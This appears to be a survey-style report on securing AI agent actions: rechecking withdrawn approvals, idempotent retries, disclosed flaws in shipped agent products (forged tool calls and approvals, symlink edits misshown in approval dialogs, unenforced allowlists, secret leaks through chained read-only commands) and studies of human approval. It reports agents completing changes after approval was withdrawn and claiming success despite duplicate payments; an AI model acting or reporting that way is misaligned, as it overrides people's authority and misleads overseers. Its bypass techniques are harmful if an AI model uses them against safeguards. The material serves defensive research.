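About 0.13 seconds still pass between the check and the action. When the researchers tried to change the page during this interval, they succeeded in 2 of 1,000 attempts with one strategy and 3 of 1,000 with another. Unlike Watson's attacking program, a website can't easily predict when the check will happen. Monitoring the page can't detect changes elsewhere on the computer, a limitation that *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) raises for agents that control a whole desktop.

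### Agents whose approval is withdrawn

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) directly tested changes in permission like the one in the Berlin timeline. Five models worked on 18 tasks that required lasting changes to records. Their instructions allowed a change only while its approval and the conditions it depended on still held. Partway through, the approval or one of those conditions changed. The agent either received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool for looking up the current status. The table shows how often the agent still completed the task without valid authority.

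| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |

Fable's totals are lower because its provider's safety filter refused some of the runs. Without a signal, the agent could not have avoided many of these failures, because its tools could reveal only 14 of the 36 changes. Even among those 14, GPT-5.6 Sol acted without authority in 8 and Gemma in 13. The status tool helped only the models that used it. GPT-5.6 Sol looked up the status after the change in 34 runs, and Sonnet did so in 12.

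In three τ-bench tasks, Santos-Grueiro withdrew approval just before the agent was due to make a change. The agents still made 13 unauthorised changes, and all 13 runs got full marks on the benchmark.

### Checking again and binding the approval

The most direct fix is to repeat the check when the action runs. In the access-request design from Biometric Update, the service that grants access also checks that the approver still has authority over the dashboard. If the employee has left the relevant account, the service pauses for review.

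A second check could test whether anything about the order has changed, or only whether the relevant facts still hold. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compares these options. If a colleague adds a delivery note, the order's version number changes and a version check stops the refund unnecessarily. A check on the relevant facts would let the refund through, but stop it if the colleague had already refunded the customer. But someone has to list those facts, and this check ignores anything they leave out.

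The approval should also name the exact action, including its target, amount and the version of the record the approver relied on. Otherwise the executor may combine facts from different approvals. Suppose one manager approves a refund at version 7 of an order. The order then changes to version 8, and a second manager approves the refund but later withdraws the approval. A checker that tests each condition separately finds one approval that is still valid and another that matches version 8, so the refund is paid even though neither approval meets both conditions. Santos-Grueiro therefore requires a single approval to meet every condition.

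Binding an approval to a specific action catches substitutions made after the approval. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 flaws, since fixed, from three agent products, and five of them involved a change after approval, such as a rewritten script. Binding can't correct an approval dialog that misdescribed the action to the person.

### One transaction, or a short-lived reservation

A second check still leaves a gap, however short, unless nothing can change before the action. If the staff rights and the refund ledger are in the same database, a transaction can close it:

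```
begin transaction
    lock the employee's rights and the order
    stop unless the employee may refund 120 euros
    stop unless the order is paid and not yet refunded
    record the refund as authorised
commit
```

A manager's withdrawal now either takes effect before the check and stops the refund, or takes effect after the commit. The bank's transfer happens outside the database, so the shop still has to decide when a withdrawal comes too late.

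Many companies keep permissions and payments in separate systems, so a single transaction can't lock both. For these cases, Santos-Grueiro proposes a reservation, in which the approval service issues a short-lived, single-use token for one exact action. The payment service uses up the token in the same step as the refund.

The drawback is that a token still works after permission is withdrawn, until it expires. If a token lasts *τ* seconds and each system's clock is within *ε* seconds of the correct time, the refund can happen up to *τ* + 2*ε* seconds after the token is issued. With *τ* = 30 and *ε* = 1, an employee who has lost the right to make refunds could still make one for up to 32 seconds. A shorter lifetime reduces this risk but makes legitimate tokens more likely to expire in a queue. *Approved Too Late* (2026) notes that existing guardrails don't estimate how long an approval will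 remain valid, so developers have little to guide their choice of lifetime.

In the experiments with withdrawn approvals, no unauthorised change got through when the service rechecked authority in the same step as the change. This result was guaranteed, since the service and the scoring code applied the same rule. The service also refused no changes in the runs where approval stayed valid, which is more informative. In a separate timing test, the checking software added less than a millisecond on average to operations that took about 50 milliseconds.

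### Retries and double payments

The executor can also cause harm when it doesn't know whether an action has already happened. Suppose the payment service makes the Berlin refund but its reply gets lost:

```
10:00:09  executor asks for a refund of 120 euros on ORD-58213
10:00:10  payment service pays 120 euros, but its reply gets lost
10:00:39  executor stops waiting and sends the request again
10:00:40  payment service pays another 120 euros
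```

An idempotency key prevents duplicate payments. The executor sends the same unique label with every attempt at a given payment, so the payment service can return the first result without paying again.

Checking whether a refund went through before retrying it often prevents a duplicate, but it can fail when the first request is delayed. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine models on simulated services with deliberate faults. When an action had succeeded but the reply was lost, the six strongest models repeated it in 0.5% of runs, because they checked first. When the original request was delayed, they repeated it in 56%. In those runs, the model checked, found nothing and retried, and then the original request also arrived.

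Li proves that a client can't solve this problem by checking whether a request took effect, however often it checks, unless the delay has a known limit. A lost request and a late one look identical until the late one arrives, so a client that always resends lost requests will sometimes duplicate late ones. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, waiting 120 seconds before checking led to each action being done exactly once in 99% of runs. With delays of up to two hours, waiting an hour achieved this in only 84% of runs.

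Changing the services worked better. At first, only some of them accepted keys. Li then extended keys to every action that could cause a duplicate, and the rate of duplicates across four models changed as follows:

| Fault | Keys on some actions | Keys wherever needed |
|---|---|---|
| Action done, reply lost | 9% | 4% |
| Action done, service reports an error | 21% | 6% |
| Request delayed | 61% | 9% |
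| Batch half done | 25% | 0% |
| Network delivers the request twice | 74% | 7% |

These rates apply only when the fault occurs, so they don't show how common duplicates are in practice. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first attempt without a key or changed the key for the retry. The executor should therefore create the key itself and store it with the approved action. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes a key from the agent, the type of action, its details and a block of time. If software recomputes the key in a later block, the retry will look like a new request.

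Developers should also check whether their network libraries retry by default, as many do. In Li's tests, every action was done exactly once in 72% of runs without automatic retries, but in only 50% of runs with them. Agents claimed success in 90% of the runs that produced a duplicate, so developers can't rely on agents' reports to detect the problem.

Retries also complicate single-use approvals. If the first attempt used up the approval and paid the refund, a retry should return the stored result, even if the employee has since lost the right to make refunds. If the first attempt never arrived, the retry would make the first payment, so it needs a current permission check.

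### Partial failure and actions that can't be undone

A request with several actions can fail partway. If the Berlin refund succeeds and the data transfer times out, the assistant shouldn't start the whole request again. Each action needs its own key and record of whether it is finished, unfinished or uncertain. Similarly, if a service has stored half the rows in a batch, the executor should send only the missing ones, unless the service can resume the batch under its original key.

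Reversing a mistake doesn't always repair it. The shop can ask a customer to return a second refund, but she may already have spent it. The shop can't recall an email, and deleting an order record from the American processor's system doesn't erase what its staff have read. Li counts a duplicate even if the agent later reverses it, because a refunded customer was still charged twice.

If an action can't be undone and the service accepts no key, an executor that is unsure whether the first attempt worked should hold the retry and ask a person to find out. When a service offered no way to look up past actions, the strongest models did this themselves, asking a human operator in 87% of runs where the action had taken effect or was about to, and duplicating it in 13%. When they could look up past actions, they mostly relied on the answer and duplicated the action in 28% to 31% of runs.

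## Vulnerabilities found in shipped agent products

The experiments described so far mostly used agents that researchers had set up for testing. Other researchers look for flaws in agents that companies sell or release. They usually report a flaw to the vendor privately and publish the details later. The flaw may then get a CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalogue, and a CVSS score, which rates its severity from 0 to 10.

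These reports show that a flaw existed in one version of a product, and the evidence is strongest when the vendor confirms the flaw and changes the code. They can't show how common such flaws are, because the finders chose which products to examine and people rarely publish a report when they find nothing. A severity score rates how easily someone could exploit a flaw and how much damage would follow, not how often attackers use it. Several of the finders work for companies that sell security products or testing, so they have an interest in making a flaw sound important.

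### Tool calls that the model never made

An agent's software normally receives a tool call from the model and runs it. In August 2026, Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi, the founders of the company Stealth, presented a group of flaws that let someone else supply the call or its approval. They named the pattern CoreBreak. The Hacker News (2026) reports that it affected agent software from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google and Vercel, a company that makes tools for web developers. In each case, the software accepted data that looked right without checking where it came from.

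An attacker who can supply a tool call directly doesn't have to mislead the model. In several of the cases the model never ran, so the system prompt and the filters around the model had no effect. The attacker was still limited to the tools the developer had given the agent.

AWS's flaw was in AgentCore, a service that runs agents for customers. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026), a signed-in user could include a tool call in a request, and the service could execute it without running the model. The flaw has a CVSS score of 8.6. By 31 July, AWS had changed its servers to reject such calls, so customers didn't have to install anything.

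That fix doesn't cover Strands, AWS's open-source toolkit for building agents. Ingber and Ivgi say that AgentCore's software is built on Strands, and The Hacker News found a comparable shortcut still in the Strands code on 5 August. A contributor had warned about the shortcut in April and proposed removing it, but the proposal was closed in June and the code didn't change. Ingber and Ivgi say AWS told them that customers are responsible for this behaviour under its "shared-responsibility model", which divides security duties between AWS and its customers. AWS added a documentation page telling developers to build the message history from their own application and never from input that a caller can influence.

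AWS's position has some merit, because a toolkit can't determine who may write to an application's message history, and an application that keeps outsiders away from that history isn't exposed. But each application's safety then depends on its developer having read the page. Strands also has a narrower path for resuming interrupted work, which restores a call that the agent stored, so it isn't obvious why the toolkit needs the broader one.

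Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) lets developers require a person's confirmation before a sensitive tool runs. An attacker who could alter the session's history could forge this confirmation, because ADK didn't check that the confirmation matched the original call's tool and arguments, or that the tool belonged to the agent. The flaw, CVE-2026-18236, has a severity score of 9.3. Version 2.5.0, released on 16 July, adds these checks.

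The same version fixes a second flaw. In a mode for resuming sessions, ADK accepted tool calls inside messages that a user had written. The people who found it say Google gave it no CVE number because the mode is off by default. A company that follows only CVE numbers would therefore not have learned of it.

Vercel's flaws were in packages that connect two coding agents to tools outside their sandbox. The software identified its own helper program by a file path, which other code in the sandbox could imitate. An attacker needed to have malicious code in the sandbox already, which partly explains the lower score of 6.3. Since 10 July, the software has accepted a request only if it matches a short-lived, single-use authorisation for the exact tool and input that the software detected in the model's output. In June, Vercel had fixed a separate flaw that let a client forge approvals, and credited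 Anthropic's security team and its model Claude. Vercel afterwards introduced signed approvals, which developers have to switch on.

How much CoreBreak matters depends on where a product keeps its rules. If the Berlin shop wrote its 200-euro limit only in the system prompt, no limit would apply to a forged call for 900 euros. A checker in front of the executor would refuse the call regardless of who wrote it. Proof that the model made a call can't replace that check, because a misled model could make the same call itself.

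Forged approvals are a more serious problem for a well-designed pipeline because it has to rely on the channel through which people approve actions. Google's fix compares the approval with the call recorded in the session, so the application must also protect that record.

The advisories and CVE records don't indicate whether anyone exploited these flaws before they were fixed. Ingber and Ivgi sent working demonstrations to the vendors but haven't published them.

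### Arguments that the model shouldn't control

Even a genuine call from the model can contain a field that the model should never fill in. AWS's *CVE-2026-19111* (2026) describes this flaw in Strands tools that store an agent's memories. The tools separated one customer's memories from another's only by a field called the namespace, and they let the model choose its value.

AWS's *CVE-2026-18394* (2026) describes a related flaw in a tool that sends web requests. Operators could restrict the tool to sending a credential only to approved hosts. But the model could also choose a proxy, an intermediate server that relays the request, and the restriction didn't cover that choice.

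Typed arguments wouldn't have prevented either flaw, because another customer's namespace is a valid value. The Berlin pipeline avoids the problem for identity by taking the employee's name from the signed-in session. The same approach suits any argument that determines whose data a tool reads or where it sends a credential.

### A restriction that only the interface enforced

Amazon Quick, an AWS service for analysing business data, has built-in AI chat agents that administrators can switch off through the custom permissions feature. Jason Kao, the founder of Fog Security, switched them off for a whole account and then signed in as an ordinary user. The chat had disappeared from the screen, but the server still responded when he sent it a request directly (Help Net Security, *Amazon Quick authorization bypass let users reach blocked AI chat agents*, 2026).

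The flaw was assuming that users reach the server only through the interface. Anyone who can sign in can also send requests directly, so hiding a button doesn't block the action behind it. The server enforced the rule on one route but not on the neighbouring one. Under the same settings, it refused a request to search for agents, according to the finder's own report, *QuickSight Authorization Bypass* (jcow, 2026).

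Administrators could block the chat agents specifically only through custom permissions, because AWS's general access policies don't apply to individual features inside Quick. Their only other option was to move users to a very limited role that can do little more than read dashboards. AWS also creates a default chat agent in every account, so even companies that had never set one up had an agent that could be reached.

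Kao reported the flaw on 4 March 2026, and AWS finished deploying a server-side check on 12 March. AWS rated the severity as "none", told no customers and published no advisory. Kao objected that administrators had relied on a restriction that didn't work, and compared AWS to someone who says a door is locked when it is "merely closed and not locked". In May, AWS told Help Net Security that no customer data had been at risk.

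The two sides were measuring different harms. AWS's documentation, as jcow quotes it, gives the default agent access to data and actions "based on user permissions". If so, a user who got past the restriction would learn nothing they couldn't already look up, and Fog Security found no access to other companies' accounts. This supports a low rating for data exposure, but not a rating of "none" for a company that had told an auditor its staff could not use AI chat, since that statement was false and AWS never informed the company.

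In August, AWS's *Amazon Quick adds deny by default for custom permissions* (2026) announced a related change. Previously, every new AI feature was available to all users on release, and administrators could only react afterwards. They can now choose to block new features in a category until they allow them. This is the fail-safe default that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended, though administrators have to turn it on. It wouldn't have prevented the March flaw, because there the server didn't apply a correct rule.

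### A second route to the same operation

Paperclip is an open-source system for managing teams of AI agents. An operator can define a "company" of agents, including the commands each agent runs on the server. Creating a company directly required server administrator rights, but importing one from a file had the same effect and required less authority (Sagi Layani, *Breaking the Paperclip*, Oasis Security, 2026).

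By default, anyone could also register an account and approve their own credential, which was enough for the import. An outsider could therefore run commands on the server. The flaw, CVE-2026-41679, has the maximum severity score of 10.

Layani found two other flaws in the same product. Developers had to add an access check to each address on the server, and they had forgotten several. The other flaw was in Paperclip's local development mode, which treated every request from the same computer as coming from an administrator. If a developer opened a malicious website, the site could send requests through the browser with administrator access. These flaws score 8.3 and 9.6.

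Layani's point is that an agent's configuration is code, because it determines which commands run. A permission checker that judges each refund is little help if an outsider can add their own agent with its own commands. Denis Calderone of Suzu Labs told SC Media that the access checks were the only thing keeping outsiders out of the server. Paperclip's agents run commands with the full rights of the server process, so a single missing check exposed everything that process could access.

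Paperclip's developers released version 2026.416.0, which fixed the flaws, before Oasis published its findings. The lasting repair for the route that skipped authorisation is to attach the check to the operation itself, so that creating a company requires the same rights however the request arrives. To guard against forgotten checks, the server can refuse every request unless a developer has stated who may make it. Calderone recommends that local mode require a login and verify the host name in each request.

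The CVE Program's record of this flaw, *Paperclip Vulnerable to Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution via Import Authorization Bypass* (2026), is inconsistent about which versions are affected. Its text gives 2026.416.0 as the fixed version, but the field that software reads lists only versions before 2026.410.0 as affected. A company that relies on an automated scanner might therefore leave a vulnerable version running. The Hacker News found similar errors in both of Vercel's CVE records. In April, the Paperclip record's exploitation field listed a proof of concept but no attacks. That entry dates from the day the record appeared, so it provides little information about what happened later.

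### Approving one file and changing another

Coding assistants often show the user a proposed edit and wait for approval. In July 2026, the security company Wiz reported a flaw in this step in six products: Amazon Q Developer, Claude Code, Augment, Cursor, Google Antigravity and Windsurf. Wiz's *GhostApproval* traces the flaw to symbolic links, file-system entries that redirect to another file. A malicious project could include a link with a harmless name that led to a sensitive file elsewhere on the computer, such as one that controls who may log in.

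In Cursor and Antigravity, the user saw the harmless name and approved the edit, but the software changed the sensitive file, which is an interpretation mismatch. In terms of the soundness condition, the description *R* that the user judged contained an edit to a project file, while the real effects *E* included a change outside the project.

Windsurf and Amazon Q changed the file before offering the user a chance to undo it, so their dialogs couldn't prevent the change. Augment made the change without any dialog. In Claude Code, the model's reasoning correctly identified the sensitive file, but the software that built the dialog didn't use that information and showed only the harmless name.

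The vendors reacted differently:

| Product | Response by July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer | Fixed in language server 1.69.0 |
| Cursor | Fixed in version 3.0 |
| Google Antigravity | Fixed on 22 May 2026 |
| Augment | Acknowledged the report, no fix yet |
| Windsurf | Acknowledged the report, no fix yet |
| Claude Code | Rejected the report, though current versions show a warning |

Anthropic told Wiz that the case "falls outside our current threat model". Users confirm that they trust a folder when they start Claude Code in it, and in this case the user had also approved the edit. On this view, the user made both decisions and Claude Code respected them. Wiz answered that consent requires accurate information, so approving an edit to one file can't count as consent to changing another. It added that most of the vendors had treated the behaviour as a vulnerability, but didn't claim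 to have settled who is responsible for recognising a deceptive project.

Anthropic's argument has some merit, because a malicious project that a developer trusts can also do harm in other ways, such as through build scripts the developer runs. But Claude Code requests approval for individual edits even in a trusted folder, which is pointless if trusting the folder already counts as approving them. An approval dialog is useful only if it identifies what will change. Whether people read an accurate dialog carefully is a separate question that depends on their approval habits.

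Wiz and Anthropic also disagree about the dates. Anthropic later said it had added a warning about symbolic links in version 2.1.32, on 5 February 2026, nine days before Wiz reported the flaw. But Wiz lists a later version, 2.1.42, as affected. Perhaps the warning existed but didn't appear in the case Wiz tested. Both say Claude Code now has such a warning, and Wiz confirms it for versions 2.1.173 and later.

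Wiz recommends that software find the real file before it shows the dialog, warn the user if that file is outside the project, and change nothing before the user approves. The software should then write to the same file it showed. If it looks up the name again, the link may have changed in between, which is the kind of race Watson found in older security tools.

A mismatch can also arise when one program checks text and another runs it. AWS's toolkit for AgentCore has a function that installs software packages in a sandbox. The function compared each package name with a list of forbidden patterns, then built a command from the name. AWS's *CVE-2026-12530* (2026), from 17 June, reports that the list was incomplete, so a specially written name could pass the check and then be interpreted differently by the installer. AWS's *CVE-2026-16796* (2026), from five weeks later, reports another flaw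 of the same type in the same function.

The second flaw shows why a list of forbidden patterns is a poor repair, since whoever writes the list has to predict every way the installer might interpret a name. A fixed operation that takes each name as data, like a prepared database query, is safer. In both cases the commands ran inside the sandbox, which limited the damage.

### A configured rule that had no effect

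Many software projects run coding agents automatically. When a stranger submits a bug report or proposes a change, the agent reads it and may run commands, often with nobody watching. The agent may also have access to the project's secrets, such as the keys for publishing new versions.

Elad Meged of Novee Security, which does automated security testing, examined three such agents: Google's Gemini CLI, Anthropic's Claude Code Action and OpenAI's Codex CLI. He tested them on the vendors' own projects with default or recommended settings, so a customer's mistake couldn't explain the results.

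Gemini CLI let an operator list the commands that the agent may run. In the mode that approved tool calls automatically, it read this detailed list but didn't enforce it when running commands. GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026) describes a rule that permitted one harmless command for printing text but in practice allowed any command. Google's guidance recommended a strict list for projects that process strangers' bug reports, so careful operators had reason to think they were safe.

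The advisory describes a second flaw. When Gemini CLI ran without a user present, it automatically trusted the project folder and loaded settings from it. A stranger who proposed a change to the project could include settings that made Gemini CLI run harmful code. The attack involved no prompt injection and no decision by the model, SecurityWeek notes, so a better-behaved model would not have prevented it.

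The flaws have a combined score of 10, and Google credits both Meged and Dan Lisichkin of Pillar Security. Since version 0.39.1, released in April, Gemini CLI has applied the list in every mode and required operators to state that they trust a folder. This makes the decision to trust explicit but doesn't make the folder's contents any safer. According to the advisory, some automated jobs may now fail silently until their operators update the list. Operators can restore the old trust with a single setting, and someone rushing to fix a broken job might do so without reading the advice on untrusted input.

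### Safe decisions in an unsafe sequence

Claude Code Action's software approved some commands because they only read information, and by default it published the agent's output. Each choice is reasonable alone, but together they can publish a secret. In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*, Meged argues that the flaw lay in how these decisions combined, and that planted instructions were only the means of delivery. The lamps archive leaked the price list in the same way.

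*Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) summarises three flaws that Meged found in succession, each after Anthropic had repaired the one before. The first was an interpretation mismatch in which Anthropic's 23 checks for dangerous commands treated an option for a common programming tool as harmless text, but the tool interpreted it as the name of a program to run. Anthropic then removed the agent's access to the command line. Meged next extracted secrets through commands that the software approved automatically, and finally through public counters on another website, without sending anything to a server of his own.

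Anthropic paid a bounty each time. Meged says that its fixes weren't careless and that each one fixed the specific flaw. He objects to handling the flaws separately, because each repair moved the boundary of what counted as safe, and he could tell from the change where to look next. Paying for one bug at a time can therefore make a problem look solved when the underlying design is still vulnerable. He prefers the response from Google, which described its change as an update to the trust model. This is one researcher's account of his own work, but the sequence of three flaws and three repairs supports it.

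Codex CLI was vulnerable because two stages of a job shared a folder. The first stage handled untrusted material and had fewer rights than the second, but it could leave instructions in the folder that the second stage loaded as trusted. OpenAI's sandbox protected a list of sensitive paths, so any sensitive path missing from the list was unprotected. OpenAI fixed the flaw by splitting the job into isolated parts, so the second stage no longer inherits files from the first.

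Meged's general fix is to check again wherever a later stage uses an earlier result. A label such as "read-only" describes what a command does to the computer it runs on, not who may see the output, so the software needs another check before it publishes anything. A checker that records where data came from, like FORGE, could apply such a rule automatically if it monitors every channel through which data can leave, but the public counters show how hard that is to ensure. Witts reports that the vendors have patched all the vulnerabilities.

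### Failures and repairs

The table lists the repairs by type of failure. Some vendors applied only part of the repair in the last column.

| Failure | Where it occurred | Broken assumption | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing proof of origin | AgentCore, ADK, Vercel's packages | Data in the right format came from the model or an approver | Reject calls from outside, and match each approval to one exact call |
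| Model controls a security field | Strands tools | The model will name the right customer or route | Set the field from the session or fixed configuration |
| Check in the wrong layer | Amazon Quick | Users reach the server only through the interface | Check every request on the server |
| Missing authorisation in the management system | Paperclip | Every route to an operation has the same check | Attach the check to the operation, and refuse by default |
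| Interpretation mismatch | Six coding assistants, AgentCore toolkit | A name means the same to the checker and the executor | Find the real object first, then approve and use that object |
| Rule not enforced at execution | Gemini CLI | A configured rule applies in every mode | Apply the rule at execution, whatever the mode |
| Safe steps, unsafe sequence | Claude Code Action, Codex CLI | A safe result stays safe wherever it goes next | Check again at each use, and isolate stages with different rights |

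A developer can test for most of these failures without a language model. For Amazon Quick, an automated test could switch off each feature and then request it directly from the server. For Gemini CLI, a test could try one forbidden command in every mode. Unsafe sequences are harder to test because the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of tools.

### The same pitfalls in 2003

Security researchers knew most of these mistakes long before language models. *Traps and Pitfalls* (Garfinkel, 2003) describes what went wrong while Garfinkel built a tool that controlled system calls, like the wrappers that Watson later examined. The motive for such tools was familiar too. MIT's *6.1810 2025 Lecture 7* (2025) describes a web browser that opened documents with a viewer called Ghostscript. The document format could contain commands to read and write other files, and Ghostscript would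 run them even when the document came from a stranger.

Garfinkel sorted his difficulties into five groups, and each has a counterpart in agent products:

- **Copying the operating system's behaviour incorrectly.** His tool had to predict what a request would do, and sometimes predicted wrongly. The coding assistants made this mistake when they took a link's name for the file it led to.
- **Overlooking indirect paths to a resource.** Blocking one route to a file or service doesn't help if another is open, as with Paperclip's import and Amazon Quick's server.
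- **Race conditions.** Browser agents have the same problem when a page changes before they click.
- **Allowing an unsafe subset of a complex interface.** A few permitted operations may be enough to achieve a forbidden result. Claude Code Action's read-only commands had this problem.
- **Side effects of refusing a request.** A program may behave badly if it doesn't expect a refusal. Google warned of something similar when it said that its stricter list could make jobs fail silently.

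Symbolic links troubled him as well. One of his remedies was to open files without ever following links, which also breaks programs that use links legitimately. Coding assistants face the same tradeoff, since many legitimate projects contain links and warning about every one would interrupt users constantly. Wiz's proposal to warn only when a link leads outside the project is a reasonable compromise. Research on the older problem also continues, and *Clair Obscur* (Gómez Moreno, Moutafis and colleagues, 2025) proposes solutions to the pitfalls of intercepting system calls.

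CoreBreak has no close counterpart on Garfinkel's list. An operating system can identify which program made a request because the program has to hand control to the system to make it. Agent software receives a message containing a tool call, and the message carries no proof of who wrote it unless a developer has added some.

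## Evidence on human approval

Pipelines often leave a person to decide on actions that their rules can't settle. This only works if the approval dialog describes the action accurately, which it didn't in the GhostApproval flaw, and if the person notices when an accurately described action is wrong. Recent tests show that people often miss such actions.

### What a person can judge

A person can judge what an action's content means, which a permission checker does badly. The false pressure report got past even the strictest checker in Aljumaily and colleagues' tests, but an engineer who had just read the gauge would know it was wrong. At the Berlin shop, a manager can tell that a complaint doesn't justify a refund, or that an email to a supplier gives away too much.

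People can also compare an action with what they wanted. In interviews and a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners cared whether an action matched what they wanted, whether it was allowed, whether they could undo it, and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened.

A reviewer who sees only the text of the pressure report knows no more than the checker did. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes a similar problem among 36 people who oversaw agents' work on code. The participants ran tests and inspected outputs, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely.

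### What an approval must record

Under European rules for remote payments, the authentication code must match the amount and payee that the payer sees, and a change to either makes the code invalid. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) apply the same idea to agents. They argue that an approval protects an action only if a compromised agent can't produce the approval and the approval is tied to exactly the action that runs.

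For the Berlin refund, the record might look like this:

```
approved by:  employee 2291, confirmed with a passkey
agent:        shop-assistant
action:       issue_refund
object:       ORD-58213, version 7
amount:       120.00 EUR
recipient:    original_payment_method
text shown:   "Refund 120.00 EUR on ORD-58213 to the card that paid"
valid:        until 10:05:00, for one use
```

The executor can then refuse any action that differs from the record. The expiry limits how much the facts can change before the refund runs, and an investigator can read the text shown to the employee to establish what they agreed to. In the access-request design from Biometric Update, asking for a different dashboard or a higher level of access requires a new confirmation.

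Trusted software should write the text on the approval screen from the call itself. Kodathala and colleagues tested this with 15 language models in the role of approver. In one case, a user asked an agent to email a report to their boss, and the agent added a hidden copy to an outsider. All 15 models approved the email when they read the agent's own description, which didn't mention the copy, but refused when they read a card generated from the call. Across the whole test, the card raised the share of attacks caught from 30% to 98%. The models also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. A person also can't object to a recipient the screen doesn't show, but no people took part in the test, so these rates don't predict human performance.

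Many products fall short of this standard. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten software frameworks for running agents. In eight of them, they could test whether an action could still change after approval, and they found that it could in four.

### How often people approve

The best-known usage figures come from Anthropic and cover its own product, Claude Code. Anthropic published most of them to support auto mode, a feature in which a model reviews actions in place of the user.

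Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports a 97% acceptance rate and says that 25% of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off.

Experienced users approve fewer actions one by one. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports another Anthropic study, in which new users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. That can work for a coding mistake that the user can reverse,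 but not for an email that the agent has already sent.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If only 3 prompts in 100 deserved a refusal, a perfect reviewer would approve 97%. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, which suggests they think harder about plans than about prompts. But they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because they spotted a danger. To measure how well people review, researchers have to show them actions they ought to refuse.

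### Tests with human reviewers

Anthropic commissioned a test with 1,053 paid testers, who used Claude Code in an artificial environment. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

These numbers are a serious reason to worry about routine prompts, but they may exaggerate the problem because the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. The fall over a session is consistent with fatigue, but the testers who clicked through 50 prompts may have been hastier from the start.

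*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better information helps. In its main example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send it to the auditor. As with the lamps archive, the request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know what the file contains.

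The researchers divided 80 unpaid volunteers among four versions of the approval screen. Each person judged six harmful and six legitimate requests.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Arguments, the user's original instructions and a log of events | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
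| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Showing the exact arguments lowered the rate of harmful approvals by 11.7 percentage points, and adding the log and instructions lowered it by another 10.8. Stating the consequence lowered it by 7.9 points after statistical adjustment, but this benefit is less certain because the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When a violation depended on a chain of steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either of the last two screens.

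Half of the requests in this study were harmful, far more than a real user would see, so the volunteers had good reason to be suspicious. Even with the best screen, they still approved about a quarter of the harmful requests. The consequence statements in the study were also always correct, but in a separate test, the monitor that would have to produce them detected 89.2% of 120 violations. In practice, a reviewer would therefore get no statement about some harmful actions. When the monitor blocked actions without a reviewer, it reduced the share of runs with an unsafe effect from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent.

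In a study of data sharing, *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) found that 97.0% of participants allowed too much at least once and 91.1% allowed too little at least once.

### Simulated reviewers and a limit on requests

Aljumaily and colleagues used simulated reviewers to study how human approval works alongside a deterministic checker. They assumed the reviewers' error rates and did not measure them. At the request rates in their tests, the chance of catching a harmful action was:

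```
0.9 × (1 − 0.3L) × 0.93^k
```

*L*, the average number of requests per legitimate task, represents fatigue, and *k* counts earlier attempts and requests. With 0.57 requests per task, a reviewer catches about 75% of harmful actions at first and fewer later.

The researchers added this reviewer to their strictest checker, task-bound capabilities, and assumed a fully compromised model. When the agent had read untrusted material, the system asked for approval of any action that changed something, including writing a file. This reduced average harm from 0.69 to 0.26 on the ten-point scale, with an average of 0.57 approval requests per legitimate task.

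Requiring human approval only for the most dangerous tools made no difference, because the checker had already blocked every harmful call to them. The benefit came from having people review actions that the checker permitted but whose content was bad, such as the false report. A company that reserves human approval for its most powerful tools may therefore miss the harmful actions that human review would catch.

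Without a checker, the reviewer provided no dependable limit. A compromised model eventually got a severe action approved in every episode. Even a reviewer who never tired failed in 92.6% of episodes, because a small chance of error adds up over many requests. Aljumaily and colleagues then added a cap, after which the software refused all further requests in that episode:

| Requests allowed per episode | Episodes with a severe action, reviewer but no checker |
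|---|---|
| 1 | 17.3% |
| 2 | 37.4% |
| 4 | 73.2% |
| 8 | 97.8% |
| No cap | 100% |

The cap restores only a weak limit, since even a single request leads to a severe action in about one episode in six. With the strictest checker, no severe action got through with or without a cap. Capping requests at one reduced average harm from 0.24 to 0.04 with that checker, and lowered the share of legitimate tasks completed by about half a percentage point.

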